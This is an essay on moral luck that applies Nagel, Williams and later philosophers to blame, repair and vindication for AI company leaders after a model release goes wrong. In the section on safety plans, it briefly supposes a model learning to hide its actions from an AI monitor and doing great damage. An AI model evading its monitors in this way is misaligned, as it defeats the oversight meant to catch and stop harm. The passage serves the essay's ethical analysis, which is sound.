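# Judging AI leaders after the outcome is known: moral luck and the standards for blame and vindication

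## The problem: the same decision, a different outcome, a different verdict

Moral luck refers to cases in which a person rightly receives praise or blame for something that depended largely on factors outside their control. The term dates from a 1976 symposium between the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. In *Moral luck: a postscript*, Williams (1995) recalled that he had expected the term to suggest an oxymoron, since luck is not supposed to count in morality. Yet people commonly think worse of a careless driver who kills someone than of an equally careless driver who harms no one. The same conflict arises whenever someone judges a risky decision after its outcome is known.

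Decisions about powerful AI systems often follow this pattern. Suppose that two heads of AI companies, Ames and Boyd, each have a new model ready for release. Their companies have run the same tests for dangerous behaviour and got the same results. Safety staff at both companies have advised that the safeguards will probably hold, but that there is perhaps a one in fifty chance that someone will get round them and do serious harm. Ames and Boyd weigh this risk against the same benefits to users and the same fear of falling behind competitors, and both release their models. A criminal group then finds a hole in the safeguards of Ames's model and uses the model to bring down a hospital chain's computers, and patients die. Boyd's model has the same hole, but the criminals never tried that model. Ames is called before a public inquiry, while Boyd is praised on magazine covers for proving the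 doubters wrong.

Before that spring, the two knew, wanted and did the same things. The only difference between them came from the criminals' choice of target, which neither of them controlled.

### The Control Principle and four kinds of luck

Ames and Boyd differ in *resultant luck*, which is luck in how an action turns out when the person's intentions, evidence and conduct are held the same. Nobody disputes that such luck exists, but people disagree about *resultant moral luck*, which exists only if resultant luck can correctly change the moral judgment of the person who acts.

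The main reason to deny it is the *Control Principle*. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), lightly adapted, people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for depends on factors under their control. The principle explains ordinary reactions, such as why you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes when you find out that someone pushed her. A corollary is that we ought not to assess two people differently if the only other differences between them come from factors beyond their control.

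The corollary requires the same verdict for Ames and Boyd, but it doesn't determine which. Perhaps both were reckless and Boyd has escaped blame, or perhaps both chose well and the inquiry is treating Ames unfairly. The corollary also applies only to *blameworthiness*, meaning how much blame a person deserves, and not to how bad the result was or who should pay for it. It is compatible with Ames's company owing the hospitals a great deal of money that Boyd's does not.

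Nagel distinguished three further kinds of luck. *Circumstantial luck* is luck in the situations a person faces. For example, someone who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany might have led a blameless life if an employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. *Constitutive luck* is luck in the inclinations, capacities and temperament that make a person who they are. *Causal luck* is luck in how earlier events determine what a person does, which is the old problem of free will. AI executives are subject to all three. Being in charge of a laboratory in the year its models first become dangerous, for instance, is a matter of circumstantial luck. In the example of Ames and Boyd, all three kinds of luck are the same for both, and only the result differs.

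### Nagel: the outcome settles what has been done

Ordinary judgment constantly violates the corollary, as Nagel set out to show in *Moral Luck*. He begins with a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver is entirely without fault, he will feel terrible, with the special pain that Williams called agent-regret, but he has nothing to reproach himself for. If instead he is slightly at fault because he has not had his brakes checked recently, and this contributes to the child's death, he will blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he does not control whether a child runs into the road.

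Nagel suggests that in cases of this kind, overall culpability is roughly the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This fits the driver's case well. A driver who was not at fault bears no blame, however dreadful the accident. For a driver who was at fault, greater harm increases the blame already due for that fault.

Decisions under uncertainty are harder to fit, because the result seems able to turn a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. Nagel's examples are political. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, signed the Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but Munich would not be the great moral disaster he is known for. The Decembrists persuaded their troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825.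 They would be heroes if they had won and set up a constitutional government, but because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers who followed them. And if the American Revolution had ended in a bloody defeat and worse repression, the attempt would still have been noble, but Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would have had to blame themselves for their part in the suffering of other Americans.

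These cases are not equally strong. Chamberlain did something wrong whatever happened next, so he partly resembles the driver with the bad brakes, because the outcome magnified an existing fault. The defeated Americans are blamed for the consequences but keep the credit for their motives. The Decembrists come closest to a real reversal, since nothing in Nagel's description of their choice counts against them until the revolt fails. Ames and Boyd could fall under either pattern. If releasing at odds of one in fifty was careless, the patients' deaths magnify a fault that Boyd shares. If the risk was defensible, a defensible decision has been condemned because of its outcome.

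Nagel argues that in such choices "how things turn out determines what he has done." He grants that one can assess a decision by what could be known at the time, but he thinks a second kind of assessment has to wait for the result. On the Monday, both executives had released a model with a flaw. By the end of spring, Ames had released the model that shut down the hospitals, and Boyd had not. This account of what each of them did is hard to fault, but philosophers disagree about whether having done the worse thing makes Ames more blameworthy.

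Nagel argues that shock and grief cannot be what produces these shifting verdicts, because anyone can state both verdicts before knowing which applies. A parent who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath knows, while running up the stairs, that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that if it has not he has merely been careless. On the Monday, a board member could likewise have written and sealed two opinions of Ames, one for each outcome.

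Nagel also says that some acts are so bad in themselves, or so risky, that no result can make them all right. He gives no threshold for "so risky", which makes this limit difficult to apply to AI. Most people would say that no good outcome could excuse a release with an even chance of causing mass death. They would not say the same, or would say it less confidently, about a release with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a serious cyberattack.

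Nagel's argument is not a defence of harsher treatment for Ames, since he does not think his examples refute the Control Principle. He argues that the principle persuades us again each time we notice another way in which someone lacked control. But applying it to results, then circumstances, then temperament, then the causes of the will shrinks the area of genuine agency to "an extensionless point". He concludes that in a sense the problem has no solution. His account describes the conflict clearly but gives someone writing a report on Ames no rule for settling it.

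### Williams: justification that comes only afterwards

Williams's essay, also called *Moral Luck* and reproduced on the website Information Philosopher, is about whether a person can be justified, even in his own eyes, by something he could not have known when he chose. It barely discusses blame until its closing pages.

The central character is a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. His family has pressing claims on him, and he is not indifferent to them, but he leaves for Tahiti because he believes he can really become a painter only there. Nobody can tell in advance whether he will. Williams argues that only success will justify the choice. If Gauguin succeeds, he has a basis for thinking he was justified, which he would lack if he failed. As Lang (2018) points out in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, such a basis is less than a plain justification, and Williams allows that even a triumphant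 Gauguin may have nothing to say that his family is bound to accept.

Williams tries three rules that might have settled the matter before Gauguin sailed. The first allows a man to neglect his family if he is a great artist, which is useless because he cannot yet know whether he is one. The second allows it if he is convinced he is a great artist, which would excuse obstinacy and self-delusion. The third requires him to be "reasonably convinced", and Williams asks what could count as reasonable conviction here, and whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

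The head of an AI company can use the same three rules, and the first two fail for the same reasons. "Release if the safeguards will hold" requires knowledge that no one has, and "release if you are convinced that they will" favours the overconfident. The third, "release if you are reasonably convinced that they will", works better for Ames than for Gauguin, because a company can attack its own safeguards before release, hire outsiders to attack them, and look at how earlier models fared. These checks don't yield certainty, but they give a company grounds for reasonable conviction, which an untried painter may not have. Much of the absurdity that Williams found in rules set in advance comes from the kind of case he picked.

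Not every failure would show that Gauguin was wrong. Suppose an injury on the voyage leaves him unable to paint again. His family has suffered for nothing and he has no justification, but he will never find out whether he had the gift. This is *extrinsic* failure, bad luck from outside the project. *Intrinsic* failure would be to reach Tahiti, paint for years and turn out to be mediocre. That would prove him wrong because it would show, in Williams's phrase, "not just … that it failed, but that he failed." He would then be positively unjustified, rather than merely lacking a justification as he does after the injury.

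Gauguin's intrinsic luck lies almost entirely within himself, in whether he has the talent. Williams thinks this is unusual and takes a more typical case from Tolstoy. Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and the new life collapses under the demands placed on it. That failure is intrinsic to what she attempted, although much of its cause lies in Vronsky and the society around them. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without being refuted, but if he had killed himself, the failure would again have been intrinsic.

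Williams and Nagel are therefore making different arguments. According to Lang, Nagel's cases concern how much blame a person incurs within morality, whereas Williams is interested in whether an outcome can put someone partly beyond moral criticism. This is why the Gauguin example did not persuade Nagel. He objected that if success shapes the painter's deepest feelings about his choice but does not let him justify himself to others, that shows only that those feelings need not be moral ones. Williams went some way toward meeting this objection in his 1995 postscript, where he reserved "morality" for the system of ideas that promises shelter from luck and used "ethics" more broadly for the regulation of how people treat one another.

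### The reply: judge the choice on what he knew when he made it

A much simpler view is that Gauguin's choice was justified or unjustified on the day he left, depending on the information he had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* argues for this view against Williams by asking what Gauguin had reason to believe would become of his family, what signs of talent he had shown, and whether he had grounds for thinking that Tahiti would help. If he had never painted and just felt greatness in himself, that would count heavily against him, and later masterpieces would not change that. This is judgment *ex ante*, which assesses a decision by what was known or could have been known when it was made. Judgment *ex post* is made after the event, with the outcome known.

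Rosebury (1995) gives the fullest version of the reply in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*. He argues that finding things out is part of a person's moral duty, and that this duty is stricter when more is at stake. His Gauguin has to examine the assumptions that create the dilemma: that he cannot become a great painter at home, that staying would make his family happy, and that leaving would enrich the lives of people who love art. He also has to ask whether guilt about his family would ruin his work. If he does this to the best of his ability, and his values are sound, he is not to blame, even if his family then dies in misery and his talent fails. Nor does he gain moral credit if everything goes splendidly. The later "justification" is, in Rosebury's words, "just gambler's luck." As for the professors of art, the purpose of asking hard questions was to avoid a fair accusation of not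 having tried to find out, rather than to obtain certainty.

An example from Salow's *Partiality and Retrospective Justification* makes I-told-you-so verdicts look weak. A different Gauguin takes his family's life savings to Las Vegas, bets them all on zero at roulette, and wins. He is glad that he did it, but he feels sick at the risk he took. These reactions are compatible because someone can be glad of a result without approving of the choice that led to it. If success justified choices, the gambler would have no reason to feel sick.

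Williams anticipated this reply and accepts it for most of life. When a decision is one of a series, he says, people look back mainly at how well they deliberated, and their regret becomes a resolve to think better next time. Gauguin's choice is different because the outcome shapes the person who looks back. A successful Gauguin judges from inside a life that gets much of its meaning from the success, so he cannot fundamentally regret the decision that made it possible. Salow distinguishes looking back with new information, as the roulette player does, from looking back with new values. He thinks new values can matter even if we consider only the information available at the time of the decision. In his view, the original act is still wrong, but remorse is out of place, and perhaps blame from others is too.

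That concedes a lot to Williams, but it does little to help an AI executive. The new values Salow has in mind are partial ones, which grow out of a person's own relationships and projects, as when parents come to love a child they adopted for a poor reason. He accepts that, for the most part, other people's welfare and rights have roughly the same claim on everybody. The safety of hospital patients is one such consideration. It counted fully on the day of the release, and no later change in Boyd's outlook can make it count for less. There is even some reason to distrust how Boyd feels about the decision now. Lang considers six readings of Gauguin's justification and finds difficulties in all of them. On the best reading, success transforms Gauguin's outlook and frees him from overall regret. But a defender of ordinary morality can say that he no longer cares about his family as he once did,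 and Lang finds nothing in the argument that clearly rules this out. The same could be true of an executive whom a gamble has made rich and admired.

Williams himself gives another reason not to apply the Gauguin case to executives. He remarks that a trustee may not gamble with money that belongs to children in his care, even if they would receive all the winnings, and that success does nothing to remove the objection. Ames and Boyd were not exactly trustees, since nobody had entrusted the hospitals to them. But the people who bore most of the risk had not agreed to it, so the executives' position is hardly easier to defend than a trustee's. For a release decision, then, the reply seems right that success alone does not justify the choice. This does not affect Nagel's point about what each executive has done, because that point never depended on Gauguin.

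### When a safety plan fails, and when something else does

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic failure is still useful because it helps show what a bad outcome is evidence of. Suppose a company's whole case for building a dangerous model is that a second AI system will monitor everything the model does and shut it down if it misbehaves. If the model learns to hide its actions from the second system and does great damage, the failure is intrinsic, because the safety plan that was meant to justify the project did not work. If instead a flood destroys the company's data centre a month before launch and the business closes, the failure is extrinsic, because the flood does not show that the plan was unsound. In Williams's terms, the head of the company is unjustified in the first case but only lacks a justification in the second.

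Real failures are seldom so easy to classify. The safeguards were meant to keep out strangers like those who attacked the hospitals, so the attack was a failure of the project, even though Ames will want to call it a crime as external as a flood. Its cause was outside the company only in the way that Vronsky was outside Anna. A fair test, which goes a little beyond Williams, is whether the plan was meant to handle that kind of event. By this test, misuse by criminals counts as a failure of the project, and so does a model deceiving its monitors. A flood normally doesn't, though it would if the plan had relied on a single building staying dry.

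Boyd has a weaker claim to vindication than the magazine covers suggest. Williams does not discuss success through extrinsic luck, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends his idea to it: if an eccentric critic made a mediocre Gauguin famous, the painter would presumably be neither justified nor unjustified. Boyd's safeguards had a flaw that no one happened to exploit. The quiet year was therefore not a success of the safety plan, and it does not vindicate Boyd even on the theory most favourable to vindication by results.

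The distinction cannot measure blame. The company that the flood destroyed may have been pursuing a plan that no competent engineer believed in, and the company whose monitor failed may have tested it as thoroughly as anyone could. Judging the people who decided requires a standard for the decision itself, and there are three main candidates.

### Three standards for the decision

Under the *expected-effect standard*, a choice is judged by how its likely outcomes compared with those of the alternatives, given the evidence at the time. Ames and Boyd chose well by this standard if, given what the tests had shown by that Monday, releasing the model offered better prospects than delaying it or releasing it to fewer people.

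Under the *counterfactual standard*, we judge a choice by comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same case if the person had chosen differently. Would the patients be alive if Ames had waited, or would the criminals have used another company's model, perhaps Boyd's? What, if anything, would have been different if Boyd had waited?

Under the *reasoning standard*, we judge a choice by how well the decision-maker gathered evidence, weighed it and acted on it. Here we would consider whether each leader ordered the right tests, listened to the staff who had doubts, and took the one-in-fifty figure seriously before signing the release.

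## First step: say what the verdict is for

Expected effects, counterfactuals and reasoning are all standards for judging a decision, but people who demand a verdict on Ames often want something else. The patients' families want compensation, the board has to decide whether Ames should stay, and reporters ask whose fault it was. A verdict can mean at least four things: the leader deserves blame, the decision was wrong, the leader should not hold the post, or the leader or the company owes repair. Each can be true when the others are false, and the outcome bears on each differently.

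### Blame, wrongness, fitness and repair

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck makes similar distinctions. It separates judgments about a person's character, about whether a state of affairs is good or bad, about whether an action was right or wrong, and about responsibility, praise and blame. "The release was a disaster" is a judgment about a state of affairs, and even Ames could agree with it.

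Ames *deserves blame* if resentment, reproach or punishment would be fitting. The second step takes up whether the patients' deaths can add to that blame, which is the question of resultant moral luck. Either way, a bad outcome can be evidence of a fault. Wolf points out in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) that it is often hard to tell how careless someone was, and that damage makes people suspect carelessness they would otherwise have missed. But an attack that exposes poor testing at Ames's company also exposes the same poor testing at Boyd's.

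*The decision was wrong* can mean that another choice would have turned out better (wrong ex post) or that the choice was unjustified when Ames made it (wrong ex ante). The outcome counts directly toward the first judgment but is at most evidence for the second. Neither meaning implies blame. If a contractor falsified the test results and no reasonable check would have exposed the fraud, releasing the model was a mistake, but Ames is not to blame for it. If Ames instead signed the release without opening the test report, and the report in fact gave good grounds for going ahead, Ames deserves criticism even though the decision was right.

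Whether Ames *should hold the post* is a question about the future. The outcome is evidence of how well Ames is likely to judge the next release. If the outcome also leads hospitals and regulators to refuse to deal with the company while Ames runs it, the board may have to find someone else, even if it thinks Ames did nothing wrong.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale later found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. Both findings can be true because a board can have the authority to remove a leader without being obliged to use it. Participants quoted both findings in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists.

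The outcome matters most clearly to *repair*, since nobody can compensate patients who were never harmed. It is less obvious why someone who did nothing wrong should owe repair.

### The lorry driver and the insurance test

Williams discusses a lorry driver who, like the one in Nagel's example, has run over a child through no fault of his own. In the essay, which Information Philosopher reproduces, he says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. The spectator wishes the accident had not happened, but the driver also wishes he had not done it, a feeling Williams calls *agent-regret*. People will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but they would have some doubts about him if he accepted the comfort too readily.

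The driver may also want to do something for the family, and Williams offers a test of what lies behind such a wish. The test is whether the person would still feel uneasy if he knew that an insurer would pay the victim and that somebody else had already paid the premiums. If he wouldn't, the case is "external" for him, and he thinks only that someone had to bear the cost and that it was fairer for him to bear it than for the victim. Whether that view is acceptable depends partly on what was lost. Insurance can replace a fence but not a child, and the driver may look for some act that would mean something to the parents even though it could not compensate them.

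The test also applies to executives. An insurer's payment can cover the hospital chain's ruined computers, and nobody would think worse of Ames for considering that loss closed. A chief executive who considered the deaths closed too would seem to have missed something, even if the inquiry had found the release entirely reasonable.

Agent-regret differs from guilt, Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, because guilt involves fault and agent-regret need not. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die. The rifleman does not regret the death, but he regrets being one of those who caused it. Firing squads often load one rifle with a blank so that each member can persuade himself he did not fire a fatal shot, which would make little sense if the death were the only thing to regret. Other philosophers, including Rosebury on Wojtowicz's reading,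 hold that people feel agent-regret only if they think they might have been at fault. If Wojtowicz is right, an inquiry should not treat Ames's distress, or an apology, as a confession.

### Taking responsibility

Wolf compares two truck drivers who, like Nagel's, have neglected their brakes, making an accident ten per cent more likely. One kills a child. He has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels he must do something for the child's family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning and immediately books a brake repair, but he drives that day without difficulty.

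If the two drivers are equally blameworthy, it seems they should blame themselves equally. But Wolf cannot find a level of self-blame that suits both. We would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted as lightly as the lucky one, and we would worry about the lucky driver's state of mind if he felt as guilty as the other.

Wolf blames the drivers equally but asks more of the one who did the harm. She describes an unnamed virtue, a readiness to take more responsibility for one's actions and their consequences than an impartial observer would assign. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase he broke even when it is unclear whether he was at fault. The head of an agency shows it by offering to take the blame for harm the agency's practices caused.

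Wolf gives two reasons for thinking this is a virtue. The first is that it resembles generosity, because the person gives more than justice requires. That cannot be the whole explanation, since we expect the offer from the person who broke the vase and would be slightly puzzled if a bystander made it. The second is that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and someone who identifies only with what he intended holds himself apart from everyone else. A driver who says that thousands of others neglect their brakes may be right about how much blame he deserves, but it disturbs Wolf that he treats the child's death as having little to do with him.

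On this account, the deaths give Ames reason to do things that nobody asks of Boyd. Ames controls this response but not the criminals' choice of target, so the board can fairly consider the response when deciding whether Ames should stay. Wolf leaves open how much responsibility a person should take and warns that more is not always better. Her warning also applies to companies, because a chief executive who grandly accepts all the blame may discourage people from finding out which safeguard failed.

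### Answering for harm without being at fault

A virtue like generosity is a weak basis for a demand, so the families can hope that Ames will come forward, but it is not clear that they can insist. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that they can. He holds that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even without fault, if that person caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The faultless lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and all drivers have an obligation to try to prevent accidents. The parents are therefore entitled to have him explain what happened, describe the precautions he took and acknowledge his part. His answer can simply be that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control.

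Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it, even if the failure was justified. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or, if that is impossible, make it up to them another way. The driver can no longer protect the child, and Kiener argues that answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. If the driver dismisses the death as bad luck, he disrespects them and so harms them again.

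Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, and he admits that the argument is not conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the conclusion. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and a faultless accident does not reflect the driver's. The disagreement matters less for Ames, who deliberately accepted a known risk. Either view allows the families to ask for the reasons behind that decision.

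Ames might reply that the criminals did most of the harm. But Kiener thinks that AI accidents usually have many contributors, and that anyone who made even a small contribution is answerable. In one of his examples, an engineer, Carol, designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, though a larger contribution can make the duty to answer more pressing. Ames made at least a small contribution, so Ames is answerable too. Boyd has no victims to answer to, because Boyd's model harmed no one.

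### Compensation, disclosure and correction

Even if the inquiry concludes that the release was justified given everything anyone could have known, Ames's company may still owe the families and the hospitals compensation, an honest account of what happened and a repair of the hole in the safeguards. The AI consultant Alexandra Frye argues for such duties in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, on the Blog of the APA, drawing on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn. On this view, businesses are responsible for consequences that a reasonable person could anticipate. When the consequences were unforeseeable, we should judge the business more gently, but it still has to respond with quick remedies, openness, fair compensation and changes that make a repeat less likely.

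These duties depend on the outcome in different ways. Boyd's company owes no compensation because it has caused no loss. But it can still owe disclosure and correction, because the attack on Ames's model revealed a flaw that both models share. From that day, Boyd's company has just as much reason as Ames's to fix the flaw in its own model and tell the authorities about it.

Frye's real cases separate repair from fault less clearly. Air Canada denied liability after its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information, but it was found liable for negligent misrepresentation, so this was not a case of repair without fault. SafeRent, which faced claims that its tenant-screening tool disadvantaged minority applicants, paid a significant settlement and committed to change. A settlement can compensate people without anyone deciding who was at fault, so it is poor evidence of fault.

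The law can also order payment without looking for fault. Under *strict liability*, people whose activity caused damage may have to pay for it, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show a failure to take reasonable care. The case for strict liability in accidents resembles the thought behind Williams's external cases. Someone has to bear the loss, and it seems unfair to leave it with the victim when the business whose activity caused it could pay instead.

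A court that applied such a rule to Ames's company would decide who pays for the computers without having to ask whether Ames was reckless, so its judgment would not be proof of recklessness. Kiener distinguishes strict liability from answerability for a related reason. Evidence of care can protect an answerable person from blame, but it makes no difference under strict liability. Ignoring that evidence is tolerable when the rule only decides who pays, but much harder to defend when the law uses strict liability to convict and punish people, since punishment normally implies that they deserved it.

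### The blameless post-mortem

Software engineers often investigate failures without blaming anyone. A *blameless post-mortem* is a written record of an incident, its effects, its causes and the steps that should prevent a repeat. Its writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on running large computer systems, traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Google's teams decide in advance which events call for a post-mortem, such as any loss of data, and senior engineers review the draft.

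The rationale is that people who fear punishment keep quiet about problems, which then get worse, and that processes are usually easier to change than people. In one case, an engineer's well-tested update took down a critical service for four minutes before he noticed and reversed it. He described the incident at a company-wide meeting, to applause, and colleagues awarded him two bonuses. Google credits its post-mortems with reducing outages, though the chapter includes no comparison with teams that work differently.

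The people running a blameless post-mortem assume good intentions as a working rule and don't check whether the assumption is true. They could find out why the company's testers missed the hole, but their findings could not clear Ames or show that Ames was at fault.

The method also may not suit chief executives. Engineers speak openly because managers who could punish them agree not to, and those managers can still fix what went wrong. A chief executive who dominates the board has nobody above them to make that agreement or insist on repairs. Google's reviewers look for why someone had incomplete or incorrect information, but at the top of a company, the leader is often the cause. If Ames had made it clear that bad news was unwelcome, a finding that "the reporting system failed" would obscure Ames's part in the failure.

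Frightened executives hide things too, so this is not an argument for threatening them constantly. In a sensible arrangement, staff would explain in a blameless review how the hole went unnoticed. A separate review, run by people Ames cannot fire, would examine what Ames decided and whether Ames should stay.

### A dispute over an early grant to OpenAI

People who worry about the risks of AI have disagreed in much this way about a grant to OpenAI. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. The funder expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, especially from a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money.

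*Hot take*, a forum post that calls the AI safety movement too sectarian, mentions a later suggestion to "blacklist" anyone who decided to make the grant. This is a verdict about whether those people are fit to have influence. To support it, someone would have to show that the decision revealed poor judgment given what was known in 2017, and that the same people would be likely to judge badly again. Disliking what OpenAI later became is not enough. The post treats such reactions as legitimate responses to a perceived increase in risk, but says that they have done or will do more harm than good. Someone who thinks the grant was a terrible mistake could still accept that objection to blacklisting.

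Other people wanted to learn from the episode without punishing anyone. In *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one participant asked what had gone wrong with effective altruists' involvement in OpenAI. The participant thought it was probably too late to apply any lessons there, but perhaps not at other companies such as Anthropic. Someone replied by questioning whether anything had gone wrong. They said that people had handled a difficult situation as well as they could, and that without knowing what would have happened otherwise, it was not evident that effective altruists had failed. Although the question was about lessons, much of the reply defended people against blame. Still, the person replying agreed that it was worth asking whether anyone had handled some part of the situation badly.

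Another participant thought the answer depended on what people believed about AI. Those who expect today's methods to lead soon to human-level AI may think the involvement made extinction much more likely. Those who don't may think the real damage was to effective altruism, which became too absorbed in AI safety and then suffered from the fight over Altman's dismissal. Even an inquiry that assigns no blame has to decide what counts as a bad result.

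Open Philanthropy had partly settled this in advance. It planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one at the end of the three years, to ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk and whether the partnership was helping to make it one. Those questions are about results, and the answers can be useful even if nobody is at fault. But Open Philanthropy would be reviewing its own decision, and its announcement did not promise to publish the findings. Critics who want more can reasonably ask it to explain the decision without asking for anyone's removal.

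| Verdict | Question asked | Does the outcome count? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader deserves blame | How much reproach does this person deserve? | As evidence of fault; whether it can add to the blame is disputed |
| The decision was wrong | Ex ante: was it justified on what could be known? Ex post: would another choice have turned out better? | Ex ante, only as evidence; ex post, yes |
| The leader should not hold the post | Should this person make the next decision? | As evidence of judgment, and where it affects the ability to do the job |
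| The leader or company owes repair | What is owed, to whom, and who should provide it? | Yes for compensation; disclosure and correction can be due before any harm |

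## Second step: decide whether the outcome may change the blame

Suppose the inquiry finds that Ames was at fault. The safety staff had asked for two more weeks to attack the safeguards, nothing important depended on the release date, and Ames refused. Boyd refused the same request. Both deserve some blame for refusing. But the criminals chose Ames's model, and patients died. It is less clear whether this makes Ames more blameworthy than Boyd. Defenders of resultant moral luck think it does, and sceptics disagree.

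### Responsible for more, or more responsible

If the families say that Ames is responsible for these deaths and Boyd is responsible for none, a sceptic can agree without blaming Ames more. Michael Zimmerman's *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), which Dana Nelkin discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia, separates the *scope* of responsibility, meaning what a person is responsible for, from its *degree*, meaning how responsible the person is. A murderer whose plan succeeds is responsible for a death, and someone whose identical plan fails by luck is not, but the two are equally to blame. Khoury, in a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics, quotes Zimmerman's summary that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing." On this view, Ames is responsible for the patients' deaths, but being responsible for more things does not make Ames more to blame.

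Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, thinks Zimmerman has argued for only half of what he needs. Tiffany treats deserved blame as the product of two things, the wrongness of the act (W) and the person's responsibility for it (R), which runs from 0 for someone with a full excuse to 1 for someone with none:

blame = W × R

Zimmerman thinks a death adds nothing to the blame because the assassin has no further control after firing. That is a reason to think R is the same whether or not the victim dies, but not a reason to think W is. Tiffany imagines another assailant, who has as much control as the assassin but intends only to wound. This assailant deserves less blame, and since the control is the same, the difference must come from the wrongness of the act.

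Suppose Ames and Boyd each had a responsibility of 0.8 for a hurried release whose wrongness was 5 out of 10. Each then deserves 4 units of blame. If the deaths raise the wrongness of Ames's act to 9, Ames deserves 7.2 units and Boyd still deserves 4, although they had the same control. Tiffany warns that nobody can calculate blame this precisely, but the formula is useful because it shows that the disagreement is about W, the wrongness of the act.

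A sceptic can reply that W, too, depends only on what the act reveals about the person's will. The philosopher Peter Graham, whom Tiffany discusses, imagines that Bloggs and Jiggles each fire at Gomez with the same intention. Bloggs hits her in the leg, but a baseball knocks Jiggles's bullet off course. Graham holds that Gomez could not fittingly resent one of them more than the other. Tiffany responds with a case in which two professional dancers are shot at. One is hit in the leg, loses her career and ends up serving drinks in the lobby of a ballet company. The other is saved by a falling chandelier that blocks the shot, and she becomes a principal dancer. Tiffany finds it entirely appropriate for the injured dancer to seethe with resentment, but thinks the same resentment would not suit the other dancer.

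Many readers will find that example persuasive, but Tiffany accepts that some will not, and admits to having no argument against philosophers who think people are blameworthy only for their intentions and attitudes. So Tiffany has found a gap in Zimmerman's reasoning, but has not shown that the deaths make Ames's act more wrong in the way that matters for blame.

### The coach and the last shot

Enoch (2019), in *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, starts from judgments about rationality. As Nelkin describes the argument, a basketball coach has to decide who should take the final shot of a tied game. We can judge how rational her choice was, given the probabilities she had, without waiting to see whether the ball goes in. So at least one familiar kind of assessment doesn't depend on luck in results, and moral assessment could be another.

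To show that it really is, Enoch asks why we would want such an assessment. He answers that we care about predicting what people will do, and that how well someone handled their situation is a better guide than whether one particular attempt succeeded. By this reasoning, a judge should assess the refusal of the two extra weeks without considering the outcome. Ames and Boyd faced the same situation and handled it in the same way, so they get the same assessment.

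Nelkin has doubts about the part of the argument about prediction, because people often do predict from past outcomes, whether or not they should. But she thinks the parallel with rationality is close enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says morality works differently.

There are at least two ways to try to meet that burden. One is to point out that some intellectual honours do depend on results. Nagel remarks in a note that nobody wins a Nobel Prize for being wrong, "no matter how brilliant their reasoning." This barely weakens Enoch's argument, because a prize committee rewards the discovery, and nobody concludes that the unlucky scientist reasoned badly. The other is to say that a missed basket wrongs no one. The families resent Ames for what Ames did to them, whereas I-told-you-so criticism of a coach is about competence. Enoch's example is therefore a strong argument that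 a luck-free assessment of Ames is possible and worth having, but a weaker argument that the families have no further complaint.

### Two assassins and a theory of causation

Some philosophers think that people are more blameworthy for a harm if they contributed more to causing it. Sara Bernstein compares two shootings. In the first, two assassins fire at a victim and either bullet alone would have killed him. In the second, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit him. It isn't obvious which pair contributed more. If causing a death means transferring the energy that brings it about, the first pair seems to have contributed more, because each assassin supplied enough to kill. If it means that the death depended on what you did, the second pair seems to have contributed more, because both assassins were needed.

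Matt Talbert (2024), whose argument Nelkin summarises, finds it implausible that anyone must choose between these theories of causation before deciding how blameworthy the assassins are. So the size of a person's causal contribution seems to make no difference to how much blame they deserve. Since an outcome could affect how much blame a person deserves only through their causal connection to it, Talbert concludes that the outcome makes no difference either.

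This argument has a gap. The two shootings differ in how much each assassin contributed, but all four assassins contributed something. A defender of resultant moral luck could therefore reply that it matters only whether you helped to cause the death, not how much. To test this reply, suppose the inquiry discovers that an unrelated power failure had shut down the hospitals' computers an hour before the attack, so Ames's model killed nobody. The company might no longer owe the families anything, but nobody would have learned anything new about why Ames refused the two weeks, and it would be odd to think better of the refusal. That favours Talbert, although someone who already believes that deaths add to blame may not find it odd.

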